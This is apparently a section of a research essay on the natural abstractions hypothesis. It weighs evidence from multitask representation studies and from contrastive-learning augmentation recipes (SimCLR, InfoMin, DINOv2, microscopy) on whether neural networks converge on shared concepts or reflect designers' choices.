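Xu trained one encoder to match views of the same scene and another to predict the next token, then froze both. Xu added 1% noise to each encoder's code and trained identical linear classifiers to predict the token from it, using 512 labelled examples. The view-matching encoder aligned better with the scene, but its classifier had an average loss of 0.674 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.693 for blind guessing. The other encoder's classifier had a loss of 0.387, compared with 0.3865 for perfect knowledge of the state.

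When Xu made the token depend on the scene alone, the ranking reversed, and the view-matching encoder did better by 0.017 nats. This check was smaller, with only one training run of the encoder. In both versions, the task determined whether $U$ was a nuisance or useful context.

A defender can correctly answer that neither encoder was general, and that a system which had to both recognise scenes and predict words would keep both $S$ and $U$. This is how the second reply is meant to work. But the experiment also exposes a weakness in theorems about equivalent information, which can count information as present even when no realistic system could use it. Without the added noise, every trained encoder gave the four states four different codes, so an ideal reader could have recovered everything, even though the closest codes were less than $10^{-15}$ apart.

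### Does broader training make models more alike?

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the multitask explanation directly. The world consisted of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers saw code names for the cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are, but never saw the coordinates.

Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities very differently. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, angle questions a curved sheet, and compass questions scattered clusters. Park could still recover the coordinates from most of these networks with a linear probe, so those networks had similar information in different arrangements. The distance network differed most from the others, even though the distances between all the cities determine the map, apart from shifts, rotations and reflections.

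Training networks on two or three kinds of question made them much more alike than training them on one, even when the networks had no kind of question in common. Their average CKA reached about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks had also answered their own questions accurately, so better performance doesn't explain the greater similarity.

The second reply predicts this result, which is the clearest evidence for that reply so far. But all seven kinds of question depend on the same two coordinates, so the networks' different tasks shared the same subject matter. The networks also all had the same architecture.

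The networks also didn't always use their shared representation when they learned about new cities. Park took a network trained on all seven kinds of question and trained it further on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When these included distance questions, the network tended to place the new cities off its existing map, and the errors in their recovered coordinates were nearly ten times as large.

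In richer worlds the results are less tidy. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small networks on properties of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. One property is how often a number is followed by a smaller one. They compared networks whose training sets had no property in common:

| Properties per network | Mathematical relation between the two sets | Average CKA |
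|---|---|---|
| 1 | unrelated | 0.09 |
| 1 | related | 0.14 |
| 4 | no related pairs | 0.29 |
| 4 | one related pair | 0.28 |
| 4 | two related pairs | 0.27 |
| 4 | four related pairs | 0.36 |

Systems trained on four properties agreed more than systems trained on one, even when the properties were unrelated, as Huh and colleagues would expect. But these figures come from separate experiments, and adding related pairs didn't raise agreement steadily. All the scores are far below Park's 0.85. The theorem about spanning questions may explain why, since a few questions can cover a space of two coordinates, but four properties are far too few to determine the order of up to 30 numbers.

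The choice of tasks also mattered more than their number in one of Meng and colleagues' tests on whole numbers. They trained transformers on several arithmetic tasks, then gave them twenty examples of a new one, subtracting 1. Transformers trained on eight tasks that included adding 1 reached 72% accuracy on the new task, and 17% when the researchers left out adding 1. Those trained on sixteen tasks, including adding 1, reached 21%, or 36% with twice as much training. Accuracy was lower with sixteen tasks partly because a fixed amount of training leaves less practice for each task when there are more of them.

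Studies of larger models differ on how much the training objective affects the similarity of representations. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. It concluded that the objective may slightly affect how universal a model's representations are, but that no single design factor accounts for universality. Bangachev and colleagues found that sharing a text objective strongly increased the alignment between two models, while different image-text objectives reduced it. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that earlier research also found that different objectives and tasks make representations diverge.

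### Who decides what counts as general?

Designers choose the tasks as well as the pairs. The two choices differ in that an engineer who asks for a system that predicts how a gas will push on a piston can't also choose which quantities predict it, because physics determines those. But people still decide whether a system ever has to answer questions about pistons or the colour of lawns. Laboratories that compete to build general systems mostly draw their tasks from the same range of human work, so covering a broad range of tasks doesn't by itself make their designs independent.

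Wentworth's test also requires a way to tell which systems are general enough to count. In his reply to Harwood, he says that a fully general system must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that is the definition, general systems share those abstractions no matter what the world is like, and a capable system that lacked them would not qualify as general.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this circle by defining generality through performance. An evaluator can measure the success rate $1-\delta$ and the goal length $n$ without looking at an agent's concepts. Vafidis and colleagues also state their condition on the questions without referring to the agent's concepts. But both definitions are relative to a list of states or coordinates, so an agent can count as fully general about temperature and volume while knowing nothing about colour.

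For a fair test, researchers could fix a broad range of tasks before looking for any particular concept, and have people with different interests choose the training tasks. If several systems did well across the whole range and one of them did so without the concept of *temperature*, that would count against *temperature* as a natural abstraction by Wentworth's standard. If a weaker system lacked the concept, that would be very little evidence against it.

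Testing whether natural abstractions form a discrete set does not require a threshold for generality. In Park's world, researchers could gradually shift the training mix from distance questions to compass questions and watch how the arrangement of cities changes. If the set is discrete, the arrangement should jump between a few forms, and a smooth drift would count against the claim. Park found considerable variation between single-task networks that differed only in their random seed. But those networks were as narrow as Harwood's players, and the variation was smaller after training on several tasks.

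## Are there only a few sensible ways to make views?

The third reply to the argument about shared design is that engineers could pair pictures in countless ways, but perhaps nearly all of them produce useless networks. Nobody trains real networks with the augmentation that flips an animal's class and hue together, for example. If this reply is right, laboratories arrive at similar recipes for the same reason that aircraft makers arrive at similar wings, and their shared design is itself evidence about the world.

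Every wing has to pass the same physical test, whatever the aircraft is for, so the reply depends on what test the training recipes had to pass.

### How the standard recipe arose

Parts of the recipe began as ways to stop networks from solving their training tasks with shortcuts. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) describe some of this history in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict how patches of a photograph were positioned relative to one another, and found that it used the faint colour fringes left by camera lenses. Bojanowski and Joulin found that their network relied too heavily on colour, so they removed colour from its input.

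SimCLR's mixture of crops, flips, colour changes and blur follows ideas from an earlier method, AMDIM, according to *A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (2020). Chen and colleagues added a systematic comparison of augmentations, tested singly and in pairs, and arranged the results in a grid. For each cell, they trained a network, froze it, and measured how well a linear classifier could use its codes to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Because these photographs differ in size, they always cropped both views and applied the augmentations under test to only one.

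No single augmentation gave good codes, although the networks could match views almost perfectly. Among pairs, cropping with colour distortion stood out. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network trained on crops alone can use the same colour shortcut as von Kügelgen and colleagues' network.

*Augmentations vs Algorithms* (Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues, 2024) compares augmentation recipes across six training methods. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The BYOL recipe is SimCLR's with slightly different settings, plus solarisation, which inverts bright pixels. Multi-crop adds views made from small crops.

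| Method | Crops | Crops and colour | SimCLR recipe | BYOL recipe | Multi-crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| BYOL | 65.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| MoCo v2 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| SwAV | 21.4 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 74.6 |
| DINO | 49.8 | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 75.9 |

Multi-crop beat the SimCLR recipe by about 5 percentage points on average. Changes to the algorithm contributed about 2.1 points, nearly all from using a slowly updated copy of the network to supply the training targets. A larger network added a little over 2 points. The choice of loss hardly mattered once the researchers had tuned everything else.

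So augmentations explain more of the progress on ImageNet than algorithms do, which supports the view that whoever makes the pairs has a lot of influence. But each of these five recipes builds on the last, so comparing them can't show how many quite different recipes would have worked.

Colour distortion also helped some methods far more than others, adding 46 points to SwAV's accuracy but only about 4 to BYOL's. If it worked because colour is irrelevant to what an object is, the gains should have been more even. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered the accuracy of a network trained directly on the labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so colour does help to name objects. Engineers distort it mainly because colour makes matching views too easy, so this choice reflects the training method at least as much as the world.

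### A rule that leaves the task open

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a general rule called InfoMin. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the answer that some later task requires, and $I$ mutual information. The best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ solve

$$\min_{v_1,\,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

Each view should keep all the information in the input about the answer, and the two views should share as little else as possible. Tian and colleagues prove that such views give the best representation for the task if the encoders keep exactly the information the views share.

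The InfoMin rule specifies everything except $y$, so the best views depend on the task. For the eight pictures that vary in class, hue and position, the best second view has a new random hue and position if the task is to name the animal, and a new random class and position if the task is to name the hue. If the task is to separate brown dogs and grey cats from the rest, the best views under InfoMin share only that XOR category.

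Tian and colleagues tested this dependence with videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph. The first view was a sequence of frames, and the second was a single image that shared only chosen properties with a later frame. After training, they froze each network and trained simple classifiers on its codes. Guessing would give an error rate of about 90% for both digits and backgrounds.

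| What the views share | Digit errors | Background errors | Error in digit's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

When the views shared everything, the network learned the background and ignored the digit, so even that choice wasn't neutral. An engineer has to remove the background from what the views share to get a network that recognises digits, but keep it to get one that recognises backgrounds.

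Another experiment by Tian and colleagues gives the third reply some support. They split each image into a brightness channel and two colour channels, used brightness as one view and colour as the other, and searched for better splits. A standard brightness–colour split was already close to the best they found. Lab, a similar split designed to mimic human colour vision, did about as well. They suggest that human colour perception may be nearly optimal for this kind of learning.

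Evolution and engineering may not have reached the same answer separately, because success was measured by accuracy on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten everyday categories. These categories reflect how humans sort objects, so it is less surprising that a human way of seeing colour suits them. If the two answers were independent, the structure of the world would be a good explanation for their agreement.

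### Different purposes need different views

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added random rotation as an augmentation when training MoCo, a contrastive method. Its accuracy at identifying which of four orientations a photograph was in fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy at naming objects fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so someone who tested only object naming would hardly have noticed the loss.

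Rotation can also help. Xiao and colleagues built a variant of MoCo that gives each augmentation a separate code that preserves what the augmentation changes. With rotation added, this variant classified 34.2% of objects correctly in a collection with unusual viewpoints, compared with 29.2% for the original MoCo. On blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures it did worse, at 42.7% compared with 48.2%. Randomising textures had roughly the opposite effect. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) similarly reports that colour distortion helps with most ImageNet categories but harms the recognition of flowers.

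The variant suggests that engineers don't always have to choose one set of distinctions. With separate codes for colour and rotation, it identified 44.0% of plants and animals in a collection of 1,010 species, compared with 36.2% for the original. A network can keep several sets and let each task use the ones it needs, but someone still has to decide which augmentations get their own codes.

The standard recipe can fail badly in biology. In *Exploring self-supervised learning biases for microscopy image representation*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2024) studied pictures of cells, some of which had received one of three drugs. The drugs' effects are often too subtle to see by eye. The researchers trained networks without labels, sorted the codes into two groups, and checked how well the groups matched treated and untreated cells.

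With random crops, the match was poor. Replacing the crops with rotations through any angle improved it significantly. A crop can cut off the edges of a cell, where some of the drug's effects appear. In a related test with the drug nocodazole, networks trained with random crops grouped pictures by the cells' number and size instead of their shape.

This failure counts against the third reply because treatment with a drug is not merely a human category but a physical change to the cell, yet the standard recipe discarded much of the evidence of it. Bendidi and colleagues used fairly small data sets and convolutional networks, so a larger model might discard less of it.

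A defender can answer that rotation works here for a physical reason, since a cell under a microscope has no right way up. The subject and the instrument would then determine which views are sensible, and engineers would discover them separately for each field. This reply is better than claiming that one recipe works everywhere, and it explains why *DaX* (2026), a model for tissue images, learned to ignore orientation.

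Even one subject can support several sensible ways to make views. Bendidi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same handwritten digits with two sets of augmentations. The codes grouped the pictures by digit when the augmentations were slight rotations, padding, crops and inverted colours. They grouped the pictures by the thickness and flow of the writing when the augmentations were vertical flips, strong rotations, crops and erased patches. Digits and handwriting styles are both real, and a postal service would want the first grouping while a forensic examiner would want the second.

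Specialists in tissue images don't agree on whether to alter colour either. *TAP-Path* (2026), which trains a cancer classifier, avoids strong colour changes because the stain can carry diagnostic information. *PathOrchestra* (2025) uses colour jitter and conversion to greyscale in its self-supervised training. Their different training methods may explain some of the disagreement, but the kind of image alone evidently doesn't determine which colour changes to use.

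### Views that sometimes hide the answer

InfoMin requires both views to preserve everything about the answer. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) shows that views can be useful without doing so. It points out that engineers who wanted networks to ignore hue could convert every picture to greyscale. Engineers usually distort hue at random instead, because many tasks need colour.

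Tamkin and colleagues used a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter inputs within a fixed limit so that they are as hard as possible to match. They placed digits, letters or shapes over small photographs and tested whether the trained encoder could recognise both the photographed object and the added symbol. The viewmaker often made the symbols unreadable by drawing over them.

The encoders learned to recognise the symbols anyway. With digits added, the viewmaker's encoder scored 69.3% on objects and 94.3% on digits, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for the standard SimCLR recipe. With letters added, the viewmaker did better on letters but slightly worse on objects. On plain photographs, the standard recipe scored higher, 86.2% to 84.5%.

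The proposed explanation is that hiding an easy feature some of the time forces the encoder to learn others. Tamkin and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, adding noise to the easiest feature can make the model learn the rest faster. If this explanation is right, colour distortion needn't stop networks from learning about colour, and an augmentation can be useful even though it often destroys information that a task needs.

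These results help both sides of the dispute. They widen the range of workable ways to make views, which weakens the claim that there are only a few. But the viewmaker received no labels and still targeted the digits, the letters and, in a sound experiment, the narrow band of frequencies that carried speech. So a procedure can find some of the features people care about without anyone specifying them. The researchers had added those features themselves, however, so it would be more impressive if a viewmaker did the same in unaltered photographs.

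### What ImageNet selected

Chen and colleagues scored their grid by ImageNet accuracy, Tian and colleagues used it to find the best strengths for cropping and colour distortion, and Morningstar and colleagues used it to measure progress. Moutakanni and colleagues say that engineers have optimised most self-supervised methods and their augmentations on ImageNet. So although the training used no labels, people used labels to choose the augmentations, trying many and keeping those that helped networks sort photographs into human-named categories.

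Choosing augmentations by their average score also hides which categories they hurt. When Bendidi and colleagues varied the augmentations slightly, overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on individual categories often moved in opposite directions. Small crops improved accuracy on caterpillars, which look much the same along their whole length, but reduced it on crocodiles, whose tails can be mistaken for snakes.

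If the recipe were mainly a discovery about the world, it should also do well on subjects that nobody used to tune it. Moutakanni and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, which they trained once with the full recipe and once with crops alone:

| Task | Full recipe | Crops alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fire risk in images taken from above | 59.0 | 60.9 |
| Land scenes in images taken from above | 91.9 | 92.3 |
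| Chest X-rays (VinDr) | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Traffic signs | 80.3 | 85.1 |
| Logos | 80.1 | 76.9 |

The hand-made augmentations hurt more often than they helped, although most of the differences are small. Other medical researchers have had worse results. *Self-Supervised Learning Methods for Label-Efficient Dental Caries Classification* reports that the default augmentations didn't improve the detection of tooth decay in X-rays, and that the biggest improvement came from applying colour changes less often. In *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022), switching to a typical augmentation recipe for photographs reduced a tissue classifier's accuracy from 79.6% to 75.3%. Randomly resized crops suit ImageNet because its pictures come in many sizes, whereas the magnification of a tissue image is usually known.

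Someone who believes in natural abstractions could accept all this and say that ImageNet's categories, such as dogs and teapots, are themselves natural. Tuning a recipe to them would then indirectly tune it to the world. That may be true, but it assumes the human-compatibility claim that people already use the natural abstractions, so the recipe's success isn't independent evidence for the hypothesis.

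### Fewer augmentations and more photographs

The best evidence for the third reply comes from removing parts of the recipe. Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 in four ways on 142 million images. One version kept the full recipe. The "shared" version applied the same colour distortion to both views of a picture, so training did not teach the network to ignore it. The other two left out colour distortion, blur and flips, and the last also stopped resizing crops at random. They trained each version with and without masking, in which the network fills in hidden patches. The scores are ImageNet accuracies.

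| Views | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Same distortion in both views | 84.0% | 82.6% |
| Crops with random resizing | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| Crops alone | 83.4% | 82.1% |

Dropping nearly every hand-made augmentation lowered accuracy by one percentage point with masking and 1.9 points without it. In earlier work on the much smaller ImageNet collection, SimCLR lost 27.6 points and BYOL lost 13.1 when researchers kept only resized crops. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by making a small collection effectively larger, and that they become optional with enough photographs and training.

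They also show how easy it is to get the opposite result. DINOv2 trained on ImageNet with resized crops reached only 49.6% with settings meant for larger datasets, but 78.7% with settings tuned for ImageNet. Some of the apparent need for augmentations therefore came from other training choices.

Even the network trained on crops alone gave fairly similar codes to differently augmented versions of a picture, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.69 under the full recipe. It is hard to tell how much of this similarity the network learned without knowing how similar an untrained network's codes would be. But the result fits the idea that a network can learn from large amounts of data to tolerate some changes that engineers never trained it to ignore.

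This is real progress for the defender, but it has limits. Equally accurate networks can learn different concepts, and the results on traffic signs and logos suggest that these networks did learn somewhat different things. In one comparison, the drop in performance from removing the augmentations also grew with model size, from 0.6 points to 1.5. Reizinger and colleagues list as an open question how far augmentations can be designed without prior knowledge.

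Practice has changed less than the result might suggest. DINOv3 keeps a training objective similar to DINOv2's, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation* (2025). *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) describes randomly resized crops as standard in many self-supervised methods. Most of the image models in Balestriero and LeCun's 2026 experiments also learned from crops.

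*Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) uses small crops that cover 5% to 32% of a cell image and large ones that cover 32% to 100%, exactly the ranges that DINOv2 used for photographs. It also uses flips, blur and solarisation. The crop ranges more likely came with the software than happened to suit both cells and photographs, and laboratories that inherit a recipe this way haven't discovered it independently.

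### Choices that move elsewhere

A network trained on crops alone still depends on human choices about which photographs to include. DINOv2's builders used an automatic process to collect web images that resembled those in existing curated collections, including ImageNet. Moutakanni and colleagues got an even higher score, 84.0%, with crops from ImageNet-22k, whose builders gathered photographs to illustrate thousands of nouns. A picture chosen to illustrate "dog" usually has a dog in the middle, so two crops of it often share part of the dog. Choosing photographs this way therefore partly replaces the augmentations.

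In tissue images, the choice of views can depend on magnification. *Magnification-Aware Distillation (MAD)* (2025) notes that most current models have trained almost entirely at 20×. Low magnification shows how a tissue is organised and high magnification shows the details of single cells, so this convention affects what a network can learn even before anyone chooses an augmentation. *MAD* pairs images across magnifications, and *DaX* varies the magnification continuously from 2.5× to 20×.

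Sometimes the designer chooses which images to pair. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, a review of research on cell images, describes methods that make a positive pair from two images of cells that received the same treatment, often from different batches. This removes accidental differences between batches, and it also builds the assumption that the treatment is what matters directly into the training.

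Cropping and masking have a better claim to be natural. Moutakanni and colleagues call them perhaps the only augmentations that suit almost any kind of data. Both assume that neighbouring parts of a scene tend to have something in common, which is close to the locality that Wentworth uses to divide up the world. An engineer who relies only on locality assumes much less than one who decides that colour doesn't matter. But even cropping removed the signal in the cell images.

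### A test without human labels

The third reply supports the natural abstractions hypothesis only if sensible views can be defined without human labels, in a way that rules out augmentations that tie unrelated features together, like the one that flips class and hue.

Simply deleting the task from InfoMin doesn't work, because the best views would then share nothing. Tian and colleagues tried a version without labels in which the views were channels of a learned colour space, but the views usually shared too little and results varied widely between runs. When the search started from ordinary red, green and blue channels, accuracy averaged 82.4% without labels and 86.0% with a few labels to guide it. *GIMM* (2023) approximates InfoMin without task information for graphs, which are networks of linked items. A viewmaker's budget also avoids labels, but it limits only the size of a change, so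 it would permit a senseless change that altered few pixels.

A more promising standard would keep InfoMin but replace the label $y$ with a measurement that the network never receives as input, so no human label is needed. Suppose a microphone records the animals in the eight pictures, and dogs bark and cats miaow in 95% of recordings. The animal's class then gives about 0.71 bits of information about the sound, while hue and position give none. The best views under the modified rule therefore share only class. The rule also rejects the augmentation that flips class and hue together in half of the pairs, because the altered picture no longer gives information about the sound.

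The best views could be different with a different instrument. A thermometer on the animal's back might respond to how much sunlight its coat absorbs, and the rule would then preserve hue. A proper test would therefore use many held-out measurements, such as sounds, temperatures, weights and later observations, chosen before anyone looks at what the networks learn. If nearly the same views came out best for most of these measurements, that would be good reason to call the shared recipe a discovery. If the best views changed with each instrument, agreement between laboratories on a recipe would mostly reflect agreement on what to measure.

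The results on rotation, colour and cells make the second outcome more likely for the details of a recipe. The test would still rule out a lot, because how the animals sound doesn't depend on which instruments people choose. For example, grouping brown dogs with grey cats doesn't help predict whether an animal barks.
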